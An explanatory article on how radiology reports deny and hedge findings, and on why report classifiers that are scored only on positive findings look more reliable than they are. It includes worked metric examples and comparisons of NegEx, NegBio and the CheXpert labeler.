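# Negation and uncertainty in radiology reports: why classifiers tested only on positive findings look more reliable than they are

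## How radiology reports state, deny and hedge findings

In a radiology report, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical imaging) describes what an X-ray or scan shows and gives an opinion on what it means. The main reader is the referrer, the doctor who ordered the examination and decides what to do next. Reports are still largely prose, with a findings section that describes the images and, in longer reports, a brief conclusion or "impression".

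Hospitals and researchers also run software over these reports, sometimes tens of thousands at a time, to record which patients have which findings. These programs, called report classifiers, read the free text and assign a status to each finding on a list. Older classifiers apply hand-written rules about words and phrases, while many newer ones are language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text. Both kinds face the difficulty that radiologists name many findings only to rule them out, and name others with doubt. "Large pneumothorax" and "no evidence of pneumothorax" both mention pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), but only the first patient may need a chest drain. Testing a classifier only on reports like "large pneumothorax" doesn't show how it handles denials, even if it gets every report right.

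### Why radiologists write down what is absent

In May 1896 the New York doctor William J. Morton wrote to a colleague about an abdominal radiograph, listing the visible bones and noting that there were no kidney stones. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, counts the letter among the earliest surviving radiology reports, so doctors have been reporting the absence of findings for about as long as radiology has existed.

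Radiologists report negative findings mainly because the referrer has asked a question. For a patient with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, "no pneumothorax" may be the most useful phrase in the report. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, makes answering the clinical question the first rule, and would shorten reports by keeping only the negatives that bear on it. Stating negatives also shows referrers that the radiologist looked. In a 2011 survey that both Brady and McCoubrie cite, half of the referring doctors thought that a radiologist who did not mention a feature might not have looked at it. In a 2009 survey, only 31% of hospital consultants accepted "normal examination" as a sufficient report.

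The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) warn that lists of irrelevant negatives weaken a report and can lead to unnecessary tests. They also list "missed negatives", such as a dropped "no", among the common and potentially serious errors that proofreading should catch. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an exhaustive reporting style that covers every normal structure and a minimal one that omits most of them, so two radiologists who agree completely about an image can report very different numbers of negative findings. It also distinguishes explicit negation ("no pleural effusion") from implicit negation ("pleura appear normal").

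How often radiologists deny a finding also depends on the finding. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) ran two rule-based programs on reports from a Boston hospital and counted the labels on which both agreed. Their training set covers about 223,000 examinations.

| Finding | Present | Negated | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
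| Pneumothorax | 9,317 | 42,335 | 868 |
| Pneumonia | 15,769 | 24,205 | 17,789 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 53,188 | 27,072 | 5,345 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 45,088 | 937 | 9,897 |

Radiologists denied pneumothorax more than four times as often as they reported it, and hardly ever denied atelectasis. Only about 27% of the reports that mentioned pneumonia stated that it was present. These figures come from labels assigned by programs, which did poorly on hedged wording when a radiologist checked a sample of 687 reports. The programs also read only the impression when a report had one, so the table probably understates how often radiologists deny findings.

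### Why radiologists hedge

Sometimes the image does not settle the question. One report in the Boston collection describes opacities at the base of both lungs that could be due to atelectasis, then adds that "superimposed infection cannot be excluded". McCoubrie regards this sort of doubt as unavoidable, because radiological reasoning deals in probabilities, and reserves the word "hedging" for phrasing that evades commitment. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists fear of legal trouble and the wish to soften a finding as motives alongside real diagnostic difficulty, though McCoubrie cites evidence that hedging gives no protection from liability. The motive rarely shows in the text, so "hedged" here covers any finding that a radiologist names with doubt.

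*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,473 annotated chest X-ray reports containing 14,049 findings, of which 2,066, or about 15%, were labelled "tentative". The most common hedging expression was "or", as in "atelectasis or pneumonia", which appeared 373 times. "Likely" appeared 239 times, "may" 215 and "cannot be excluded" 71.

The border between a hedge and a denial also varies between papers. Su, Babore and Kahn (2024), in *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports*, treated "There is no evidence of pneumothorax" as a denial but "No clear pneumothorax" as something short of one. *Are clinically unimportant findings qualified as benign in lumbar spine imaging reports?* lists "no evidence of" as a term of uncertainty, and Brady lists it among wordings that make a report less certain. Both readings are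 defensible, so anyone who scores a classifier has to choose one and record the choice.

### One report, marked up

Here is a short invented chest X-ray report.

> Clinical details: Fever and cough for five days, ?pneumonia.
>
> Findings: Patchy opacity in the right lower lobe. Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size normal.
>
> Impression: Right lower lobe opacity, possibly pneumonia. Small effusion.

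Suppose a classifier's list has six findings on it.

| Finding | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | "Patchy opacity in the right lower lobe" | Present |
| Pleural effusion | "Small right pleural effusion" | Present |
| Pneumothorax | "No pneumothorax" | Negated |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | "Heart size normal" | Negated, by implication |
| Pneumonia | "possibly pneumonia" | Hedged |
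| Rib fracture | none | Unmentioned |

Each place where a report names a finding is a mention, and its assertion status is what the radiologist claims about the finding there. Datasets usually label hedged findings "uncertain" and leave unmentioned ones blank. Some schemes add statuses such as "hypothetical", for the referrer's question "?pneumonia" in the clinical details, and "historical", for a pneumonia that cleared up last year. A classifier that only searches for words would find "pneumonia" in the clinical details, before the radiologist has offered any opinion.

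Findings that a report doesn't mention are hard to classify. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for scoring machine-written reports, notes that the unmentioned category overlaps heavily with the others, since radiologists often leave negative findings unstated. If a report doesn't mention a broken rib, the patient probably doesn't have one. But Rabaey and colleagues note that radiologists also omit findings that are present, for instance when a diagnosis such as heart failure already implies them. How unmentioned findings are counted can change a model's score. In *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an image model on abdominal CT using AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks scans with a finding above scans without it (50 is guessing, 100 is perfect). The model scored 92.3 when the researchers skipped unmentioned findings and 88.9 when they counted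 them as absent.

### What report classifiers are for

A hospital can use a classifier to scan each new report and alert the referrer to dangerous findings. If the classifier takes denied findings as present, false alarms will far outnumber true ones. On the Boston counts, an alert triggered by the word "pneumothorax" alone would be wrong more than four times for each time it was right. McCoubrie warns of alert fatigue, in which referrers who receive too many alerts begin to ignore genuine ones. Misreading hedged findings can also cause harm. If the classifier treats "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded" as an established clot in the lung, a patient may start blood thinners too early, and if it treats the phrase as a denial, the follow-up scan may never happen.

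Researchers also use classifiers to find patients for studies. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for pneumonia detection in radiology reports via text analysis*, searched 29,560 reports on intensive care patients for evidence of pneumonia. A classifier that misreads denials adds people without the disease to the patient group and makes the study's results less accurate. Hedged reports can also bias the group. *Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools*, which compared four programs on stroke reports, found that radiologists often used uncertain language about younger people, particularly for ischaemic stroke, and that this language led to labelling errors. Researchers who kept only the definite cases could lose young patients without noticing.

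A third use is labelling images to train other AI. *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* explains that large public collections such as MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert take their labels from routine reports, so doctors don't have to mark each image again. A classifier that produces these labels is called a labeler. If it records "no effusion" as an effusion, the image model is trained on a scan without an effusion as an example of one. Durugöl and colleagues measured a related effect on chest CT. Training on separate findings instead of whole report sentences raised their model's AUROC by 4.4 points, and more than half of the gain came from telling the model whether each finding was present or absent.

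The evidence that mishandled hedges do similar damage in training is weaker. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), researchers at Aachen and other German hospitals used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label reports on X-rays of the arm and hand, then trained image models under an "inclusive" and an "exclusive" treatment of uncertain labels. The elbow model scored 0.79 on outside data under both treatments, where 1 is perfect. But the confidence intervals ran from about 0.6 to nearly 0.9, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

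A hospital can check an image AI already in service by comparing its output with the radiologist's report. If the report classifier misreads a denied finding as present, the AI appears to have missed it. If the classifier misreads a hedged finding as certain, the comparison counts the AI as right or wrong on a case the radiologist left open. Not every hospital monitors AI this way. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic tracks 17 of its own algorithms mainly through run counts, failure logs and user feedback.

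### The measures

Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports assert a pleural effusion, and a classifier flags 110 reports, 88 of them correctly.

- Prevalence is the share of cases that truly have the finding: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are right: 88 of 110, or 0.80.
- Recall, which medical papers often call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags: 88 of 100, or 0.88.
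- Specificity is the share of cases without the finding that the classifier leaves unflagged: 878 of 900, or 0.98.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.80 × 0.88 / (0.80 + 0.88), or 0.84.
- Kappa is the agreement between two labelers, corrected for chance. Classifier and reference agree on 96.6% of reports and would agree on 81.2% by luck, so kappa is (0.966 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812), or 0.82.

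"Truly" here means according to the reference standard, the labels that the testers treat as correct, which usually come from doctors reading the reports. When there are several classes, researchers often report a weighted F1, an average of the per-class F1 scores that gives common classes more weight.

Classifiers with similar recall can differ greatly in precision. Su and colleagues asked two programs to pick out the negated terms among 2,800 terms from hospital reports. The rule-based medspaCy and the neural model CAN-BERT had almost the same recall, 0.795 and 0.785, but their precision was 0.356 and 0.768, because medspaCy wrongly marked 569 terms as negated and CAN-BERT 94. Even with a specificity of 0.961, CAN-BERT was wrong about nearly a quarter of the terms it marked, because only about 14% of all the terms were negated. The share of false alarms rises when the target is rarer. *Improving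 Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* gives the example of software that looks for mistakes in reports. If 1% of reports contain a mistake and specificity is 90%, there are about ten false alarms for every true one. Kappa needs similar care, since McCoubrie cites a study in which raters sorting findings by urgency reached a kappa of 0.7 and still disagreed on 19% of cases.

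### Four practices that pass for testing on positives

In the simplest case, the test set contains only reports that assert the finding. Recall is then the only informative measure, because specificity is undefined without negative cases and precision is 1 whenever the classifier flags any report. A program that searched for the word "pneumothorax" and ignored its context would score very well.

Some test sets include negatives, but only reports that never name the finding. This flaw is harder to notice than a complete lack of negatives, because the results include a specificity, often a high one. A search for the finding's name still does very well, since the name appears in none of the negatives. These sets lack hard negatives, which are reports that name the finding without asserting it. A test with only positive cases and a test whose negatives never name the finding are both positive-only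 evaluations in the strict sense.

Other researchers remove the hedged cases, which is reasonable because doctors disagree about how much certainty a phrase conveys. The denials stay in, so the test will still detect a classifier that ignores the word "no". But by the Boston counts, removing the hedged cases would discard about 31% of the reports that name pneumonia, and the score would describe only the clearer reports that remain.

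The last practice keeps every case and merges hedged, negated and unmentioned findings into a single class, "not positive". If the test set contains negated mentions, a classifier that flags "no pneumothorax" still produces a false positive and loses precision, so merging hides less than either form of positive-only evaluation. How much less depends on the mix of cases. Merging does hide errors within the merged class. A classifier that labels "possibly pneumonia" as absent is scored as correct, although that patient may need a second X-ray. Unmentioned findings are also plentiful and easy to classify, and in large numbers they raise specificity until errors on negated findings barely affect it. Su and colleagues instead merged uncertain mentions with asserted ones as "not negated", so their scores cannot show whether either program can tell "cardiomegaly may be present" from a plain statement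 that the heart is enlarged.

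## One classifier scored four ways: a worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A hospital has 1,000 chest X-ray reports and wants software to pick out the ones that assert a pneumothorax. Radiologists assert a pneumothorax in 50 of the reports, hedge about it in 30, deny it in 600 and never mention it in the other 320.

Two classifiers label all 1,000 reports. System A is a word search that flags any report containing "pneumothorax". System B uses some context but still flags 30 of the negative reports and 20 of the hedged ones. It labels the other 10 hedged reports "uncertain".

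| What the report says | Reports | System A flags | System B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Hedged | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Negated | 600 | 600 | 30 |
| Unmentioned | 320 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 680 | 98 |

The same flags can be scored on four test sets. "Present only" contains the 50 reports that assert the finding. "Present and unmentioned" adds the 320 that never name it. "All but hedged" has 970 reports, and "All reports" adds the 30 hedged ones, counted as not positive, for a total of 1,000.

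| Test | A: precision | A: recall | A: F1 | B: precision | B: recall | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Present and unmentioned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| All but hedged | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| All reports | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

A hospital that ran only "Present only" or "Present and unmentioned" would prefer the word search or call it a tie, since the two systems differ by two reports. When the test includes denials, the ranking reverses and the gap becomes much larger, although each system's recall stays the same.

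The example has more denials per assertion than some real collections. A radiologist checked 687 Boston reports for Johnson and colleagues, and 226 of them mentioned pneumothorax. Of those, 179 denied it, 8 hedged and 39 asserted it, which is between four and five denials per assertion, compared with twelve in the example. A word search that found exactly those 226 reports would still have a very poor F1 of 0.29. System B is fairly realistic. It recognises 95% of denials (570 of 600), and the two rule-based programs in the Boston study recognised 95.5% and 91.1% of the pneumothorax denials.

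### High accuracy, poor precision

On "All but hedged", System B makes 48 true flags, 30 false flags and 2 misses. F1 is twice the true flags divided by the sum of twice the true flags, the false flags and the misses, which gives 96 / (96 + 30 + 2), or 0.75. Precision is 48 of 78, or 61.5%, so more than a third of the flagged patients have no pneumothorax. Yet System B classifies 938 of the 970 reports correctly, an accuracy of 96.7%.

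Both figures are correct. Accuracy is high because 890 of the 970 reports have no pneumothorax and were not flagged by System B, and most of those are easy. A program that never flagged anything would reach 94.8% accuracy on the same test. On "All reports" it would reach 95.0%, compared with 94.8% for System B, whose precision there is 48 in 98, or 49%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) warns that the rarer a condition is, the easier it is to get high accuracy by calling everyone low risk.

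F1 avoids that problem because it ignores true negatives. If the hospital added 2,880 more reports that never mention pneumothorax, System B's accuracy on "All but hedged" would rise to 99.2%, but its F1 would stay at 0.75. However, Van Calster and colleagues consider it a flaw for a medical measure to ignore true negatives, and they also object that F1 changes when the tester swaps which class counts as positive. If "no pneumothorax" is the positive class, System B's F1 on "All reports" goes from 0.65 to 0.97, so a reader who sees only the score can't tell which class it describes.

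### Which cells each test leaves out

A confusion table compares the status in the reference standard with the status the classifier assigned. The table below is for System B and assumes that it classified both missed pneumothoraces as denied.

| Reference standard | B: present | B: uncertain | B: negated | B: unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present (50) | **48** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Hedged (30) | 20 | **10** | 0 | 0 |
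| Negated (600) | 30 | 0 | **570** | 0 |
| Unmentioned (320) | 0 | 0 | 0 | **320** |

"Present only" uses the top row. "Present and unmentioned" adds the bottom row, which contains no errors, so the score stays the same. Neither test includes the negated row, which contains the 30 flagged denials. "All but hedged" adds that row, and F1 falls from 0.98 to 0.75. It still omits the hedged row, where System B does worst, with 10 of 30 right.

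"All reports" uses every row but merges three of the columns, so System B gets the same credit for the 10 reports it correctly called uncertain as it would for calling them negated. Scoring each status separately distinguishes the two, and gives a recall of 33% and an F1 of 0.50 on hedged findings. A weighted average can still hide these low scores. The weighted F1 over all four statuses is 0.95, because negated and unmentioned findings make up 92% of the reports. Published chest X-ray benchmarks differ in which of these rows and columns they keep.

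The rule for hedged cases matters as much as whether the test includes them. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests, advises against discarding equivocal results. As one option, it suggests reporting figures with equivocal results counted as positive and again with them counted as negative. System B's output on "All reports" has an F1 of 0.65, which falls to 0.61 if its 10 "uncertain" labels count as flags. If a tester instead counts hedged reports as positive in the reference standard, on the ground that someone ought to follow them up, the same output has an F1 of 0.76, or 0.83 if "uncertain" labels also count as flags.

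This has also happened with a real benchmark. The *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) re-examined a comparison of AI systems that write reports from images. The benchmark's scoring software dropped any finding that the reference report left uncertain, and treated uncertainty in the machine's report as "not positive". Counting the machine's uncertain findings as positive reversed the direction of the result for one family of models. The benchmark had only 38 positive reference values across 14 labels, so a few changes could flip a comparison. The rule might matter less with more positive values.

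### Why recall on positives cannot reveal a negation error

Recall is calculated only from the top row of the confusion table. A false flag on "no pneumothorax" is counted in a different row, so it doesn't affect recall.

Let *x* be the number of the 600 denials that System B flags. Its F1 on "All but hedged" is 96 / (98 + *x*), which is 0.98 when *x* = 0, 0.75 when *x* = 30, and 0.14 when *x* = 600, where the system ignores the word "no" altogether. Its F1 on "Present only" is 96 / 98 for any value of *x*. Collecting more positive reports would make the estimate of recall more precise, but the "Present only" score would still not depend on *x*.

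On "Present and unmentioned", where no negative report mentions the finding, both systems have a specificity of 100%. On the 680 reports that do mention it, System A has a recall of 100% and a specificity of zero. According to the FDA guidance, a test whose sensitivity (recall) equals one minus its specificity has no diagnostic value, since its result doesn't depend on whether the patient has the condition. The guidance also says that studies give too optimistic a picture when they compare very healthy people with very sick ones and omit the harder cases in between. Leaving out denials similarly makes a report classifier look better than it is.

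Statisticians study the general problem as positive-unlabeled learning, where the data are some known positives and many unchecked cases. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) explains what can be estimated from such data. Known positives are enough to estimate recall. Estimating the false positive rate requires a sample of negatives, and estimating precision also requires the share of positives in the whole population.

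Unchecked reports can partly make up for the missing negatives. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) reduces the problem to estimating how many positives the unchecked reports contain. Suppose the hospital knows from "Present only" that System B's recall is 96%, and from another source that 5% of reports assert a pneumothorax. It runs System B on 1,000 unread reports and gets 98 flags. About 48 of them should be true (96% of 50), so about 50 are false and precision is 49%, which matches the true figure. But if the hospital thought 8% of reports asserted a pneumothorax, it would expect 77 true flags and estimate precision at 78%. The method also assumes that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. If they came from patients who needed a chest drain, they would tend to be large pneumothoraces that radiologists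 describe plainly, and the hospital would overestimate recall.

In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) come close to showing the effect on real reports. They trained a small language model to pick out uncertain findings. When they scored it only on sentences that contained one, precision was 0.83 and F1 was 0.75. When they scored a version of the model on all 511 test sentences, including those with no uncertain finding, precision was 0.49 and F1 was 0.62. For negated findings, F1 fell much less, from 0.96 to 0.93.

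They attribute the drop to the change of test set. That probably explains most of the drop, but not all of it, because recall on uncertain findings rose from 0.69 to 0.82. Adding sentences without the target cannot raise recall, so the model must have changed as well. It may flag findings more readily than before, which would account for some of the lost precision.

### When a positive-only test is a fair choice

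One reasonable argument for testing only on positive reports is that it saves annotation time. Shetty and colleagues put detailed annotation of a chest X-ray report at one to three minutes. At that rate, 50 positive reports take about 50 minutes to two and a half hours, and all 1,000 reports take 17 to 50 hours. Checking for a single finding would be quicker, but 1,000 reports would still take 20 times as long as 50. This saves time only if someone already has the positives, for instance from a list of treated patients. If the testers have to find 50 positives by reading reports at random, at 5% prevalence they will read about 1,000 anyway, and may as well record the denials as they go.

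A better argument is that some tasks hardly care about false flags. If a missed finding is the only costly error and a person checks everything the software flags, then recall is the number that matters. Cancer registries work roughly like this. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, built a classifier for the Kentucky registry, whose staff look through pathology reports for cancers that the law requires them to record. The version with the best F1 (0.971) missed 2.4% of reportable documents. The researchers chose one with an F1 of 0.922 instead, because it missed only 0.3%, even though it wrongly flagged 9.7% of the non-reportable documents rather than 2.1%. On a test set of about 418,000 reports this meant 478 misses and 25,448 false flags. By rough arithmetic, the registry accepts about six extra false flags for each additional report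 it catches. (Many of the 478 may not be misses at all: in a sample of 30, the researchers found nothing reportable in 26, and several contained plain denials such as "Negative for malignant cells".)

Hands and colleagues preferred recall but did not measure it alone, and they could make that trade because their test set included the negatives. They also report results on a subset that consists almost entirely of reportable documents. The classifier's F1 there was 0.989, although it flagged 78.9% of the few non-reportable documents. Their figures imply that a program that flagged every document in that subset would have an F1 of about 0.987.

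At the invented hospital, System A finds two more pneumothoraces than System B but raises 580 more false flags, or 290 for each extra patient. System A is therefore the better choice only if missing a pneumothorax is at least 290 times as bad as a wasted check. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparable judgement in surgery for ovarian tumours, where a commonly recommended threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated. Reading a report is a much smaller burden than an operation, so a ratio of 290 isn't absurd. At a minute per report, checking the extra false flags would take nearly ten hours for two more patients found, and some hospitals might accept that for a potentially fatal condition.

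The defence assumes that the person checking keeps paying attention. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* describes a "cry-wolf" effect, in which clinicians lose trust in highlighted terms when as many as 40% of them are false positives. Both systems exceed that level on "All reports", where 51% of System B's flags and 93% of System A's are false. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* cites a trial on 10,000 real reports in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, raised about 15 false alerts for every true error it found. System A would raise between 12 and 13 for every correct flag. Once alert fatigue sets in, recall in practice falls below the recall measured in the test.

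Running the classifier on a random batch of unread reports and counting the flags is an easy check that needs no annotation. The count would not give System B's precision without a good estimate of prevalence, but 680 flags against 98 would show the hospital that the word search it was about to prefer would send staff two-thirds of all its reports.

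## How rule-based and neural labelers handle "no evidence of" and "cannot exclude"

System B in the worked example misread 30 of 600 denials. Real classifiers also misread a minority of wordings, and which ones they misread depends on how they work. To read "no evidence of pneumothorax" correctly, a program has to find the name of the finding, recognise "no evidence of" as a denial, and work out which nearby findings the denial covers. Linguists call the stretch of text that a negative word applies to the word's scope.

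The best-known rule-based systems date from 2001 to 2019. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but their methods and labels are still in use. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) built its training labels with rules modelled on CheXpert's. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) uses a baseline program that looks for words of negation or uncertainty within 50 characters of a finding's name. Public X-ray collections still carry labels from the older rules, and *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement between radiologists and those labels to misread negation and context.

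### NegEx: trigger phrases and a word window

Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, describe NegEx, a short program for hospital discharge summaries. In each sentence, it removes the punctuation and replaces each finding with a code, so that "pleural effusion" counts as one word. It then looks for 35 listed phrases. Most, such as "no", "without" and "no evidence of", negate any finding that follows with at most five words in between. Two ("unlikely" and "declined") negate a finding that comes before them. Ten are "pseudo-negations" such as "not rule out", which contain a negative word but don't deny the finding, so the program doesn't treat them as negations.

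Three invented sentences show how this works:

- "No evidence of pneumothorax."
- "No focal consolidation, pulmonary oedema, pleural effusion, pneumothorax or rib fracture."
- "Cannot exclude pneumothorax."

NegEx handles the plain denial correctly. In the long list, four words separate "no" from "pneumothorax", so NegEx negates the pneumothorax. Six words separate "no" from "rib fracture", which puts the fracture outside the window, so it is recorded as if the patient had one. (The 50-character window of 2026 does worse, because "pneumothorax" starts almost 60 characters after "no".) Neither "cannot" nor "exclude" is on NegEx's list of phrases, so it labels the pneumothorax in the last sentence "not negated". It would give "large pneumothorax" the same label, because it has only two outputs.

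In a test on 1,000 sentences, where three physicians judged 1,235 mentions, NegEx reached a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 77.8% on negated findings. An older program that negated everything up to the end of the sentence had better recall (88.3%) and much worse precision (68.4%). A short window of words misses findings at the end of a list, while a long one negates findings that the doctor asserted. NegEx's list of phrases wrongly included "versus", which triggered a negation 16 times and was wrong every time, since "pneumonia versus bronchitis" expresses doubt. "Not" was right in only 58% of 24 uses, because in a sentence like "This is not the source of the infection" the patient does have an infection.

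Half of the test sentences contained none of NegEx's phrases, so the program could not wrongly negate anything in them, and its specificity was 100%. In the other half it was 82.5%. The published overall specificity, 94.5%, combines both halves.

The same group then ran an extended NegEx on 42,160 reports of ten types, in *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports* (2001). Two phrases, "no" and "no evidence", accounted for about 90% of the negations in chest X-ray reports. Physicians agreed with 97% of a sample of 813 negations, but this figure measures only precision, because the study did not count the negations that the program missed. In 2007, *ConText*, by Chapman, Chu and Dowling, added statuses for historical and hypothetical findings and for findings in someone other than the patient. By default, a negation in ConText applies through the end of the sentence. *Negation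 detection in Dutch clinical texts* explains that certain words end it earlier, such as "but" in "No signs of infection, but pneumonia persists".

### NegBio: grammar instead of distance

*NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) uses sentence structure instead of a word window. A parser first builds a graph linking each word in the sentence to the word it depends on. In "There is no evidence of tuberculous disease", both "disease" and "no" link to "evidence". NegBio follows the links from the finding and marks it as negated if they lead to "evidence" with "no" attached. Other rules cover wordings such as "lungs are clear of".

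The number of words between a negation and a finding doesn't matter in such a graph. In the long list above, grammatical links join the five findings, so NegBio can apply the "no" to the rib fracture as long as the parser draws the graph correctly. NegBio also has an "uncertain" status, which NegEx lacks.

Peng and colleagues compared the two on four datasets. They scored positive findings on two datasets, where a misread denial appears as a false positive, and negated findings on the other two.

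| Dataset | Scored on | Precision: NegEx, NegBio | Recall: NegEx, NegBio | F1: NegEx, NegBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenI (chest X-ray reports) | Positive findings | 0.772, 0.898 | 0.846, 0.850 | 0.807, 0.873 |
| ChestX-ray (900 reports) | Positive findings | 0.828, 0.944 | 0.955, 0.944 | 0.887, 0.944 |
| BioScope (977 radiology reports) | Negated findings | 0.706, 0.961 | 0.987, 0.957 | 0.823, 0.959 |
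| PK (116 general clinical documents) | Negated findings | 0.951, 0.984 | 0.912, 0.886 | 0.931, 0.933 |

Nearly all of the gain is in precision, and it almost disappears outside radiology. The researchers wrote their rules from 80% of OpenI and tested on the rest. They did no tuning on ChestX-ray, so it is the fairer of the two tests on positive findings.

With no negation step, MetaMap, the program that finds mentions, had a recall of 0.857 and a precision of 0.138 on OpenI, so about six in seven of the findings it reported were wrong. Much of that error came from two findings, pneumothorax and consolidation. Adding NegBio raised precision to 0.898 and lowered recall only slightly, to 0.850. A test of recall on positive findings alone would therefore have ranked MetaMap without NegBio slightly ahead.

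NegBio depends on a parser, and radiologists often leave out verbs. The parser could not handle phrases like "No definite pleural effusion seen, no typical findings of pulmonary edema". Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology Text Analysis System (RadText)*, also say that general clinical tools perform poorly on radiology reports because most parsers expect complete sentences.

Peng and colleagues also state that NegBio's rules missed double negatives, such as "Findings cannot exclude increasing pleural effusions". NegBio does have a rule for the passive form, "Definite infiltrate is not excluded", so its coverage depended on which variants the researchers had thought of. Peng and colleagues counted "cannot exclude" as a positive finding. The CheXpert team counted it as uncertain, so a program that followed one group's convention perfectly would be scored as wrong on these phrases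 in the other group's test.

### The CheXpert labeler: find, classify, combine

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote the *CheXpert* labeler for chest X-ray reports from Stanford Hospital. It works in three stages and reads only the impression section.

The labeler first searches for mentions of findings, using a long list of phrases that radiologists compiled by hand. It then classifies each mention with rules on the same kind of grammatical graph that NegBio uses. It applies some of the uncertainty rules first, then the negation rules, then the remaining uncertainty rules, and counts a mention that matches no rule as positive. This order lets it label "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain. One negation rule matches "exclude" followed by a finding, so a labeler that checked negation first would label the pneumothorax as negated.

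Finally, the labeler combines all mentions of a finding into one label. The finding is labeled present if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negated if all are negated. A finding with no mention stays blank. In the invented report on the patient with fever and cough, the impression gives "possibly pneumonia", so pneumonia is labeled uncertain. The labeler skips the referrer's "?pneumonia", but it also skips "No pneumothorax" in the findings section, so pneumothorax stays blank.

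Irvin and colleagues compared their labeler with the NegBio-based one used for an earlier public dataset, testing both on 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labelled. The labelers performed almost equally on negated mentions of pneumothorax, with F1 scores of 0.977 for theirs and 0.971 for the NegBio-based one. On uncertain mentions, their labeler scored 0.762 against 0.167 for pneumothorax and 0.817 against 0.250 for pneumonia.

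Those gains did not carry over to another hospital. In Johnson and colleagues' sample of 687 Boston reports, which a radiologist checked, the CheXpert labeler still had an F1 of 0.918 on denied pneumothorax, but its F1 on hedged pneumonia fell to 0.473, slightly below NegBio's 0.507. On hedged pneumothorax it fell to 0.167, though the sample had only eight such cases. The Boston radiologist may also have applied "uncertain" differently, which would lower the score without any change in the labeler.

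Reis, de Paiva and colleagues (2022), in *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, translated NegEx's phrases into Portuguese by machine, had three radiologists correct and extend them, and adapted the CheXpert labeler. The same pattern appeared on 1,000 reports, where F1 was 0.992 for denied pleural effusion and 0.308 for hedged pleural effusion. Radiologists tend to deny common findings in a few set phrases, which are easy to list and translate, but they hedge in many more ways.

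### Wordings that cause errors

The table lists forms that have caused errors in at least one of these systems or that would do so under its published rules.

| Form | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Several findings under one "no" | "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" | The CheXpert labeler recorded a fracture. NegEx loses the ends of longer lists. |
| "No change" | "no change in effusion" | The 2001 NegEx list negates the effusion. |
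| Hedge made from a negative | "cannot be entirely excluded" | The CheXpert labeler recorded the finding as present. NegBio missed "cannot exclude". |
| Symbol or abbreviation | "metastasis (–)", "R/O" (rule out) | NegEx deletes punctuation, including the minus sign. NegBio misread "R/O". |
| Finding that has gone | "pneumonia is completely resolved" | "Resolved" matched no negation rule, so the CheXpert labeler recorded pneumonia. |
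| Blanket denial | "no acute osseous abnormality" | No system finds a mention of "fracture", so it stays blank. |

These errors don't become steadily rarer in more sophisticated systems. NegEx would have labeled "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" correctly, because only three words separate the trigger from "fracture". The CheXpert labeler failed because the phrasing matched none of its negation patterns, and it counts a mention that matches no pattern as positive.

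"No change" can be hard for people to interpret too. A radiologist who writes "no change in effusion" normally means that the effusion is still there. The NegEx group later added "no change in" to the pseudo-negations for this reason, and Weng, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, warn that programs may read "No change of tumor" as "no tumor". But "heart size unchanged" leaves open whether the heart was enlarged before. Irvin and colleagues treat "heart size is stable" as uncertain, though someone with the previous report could tell whether the heart is enlarged.

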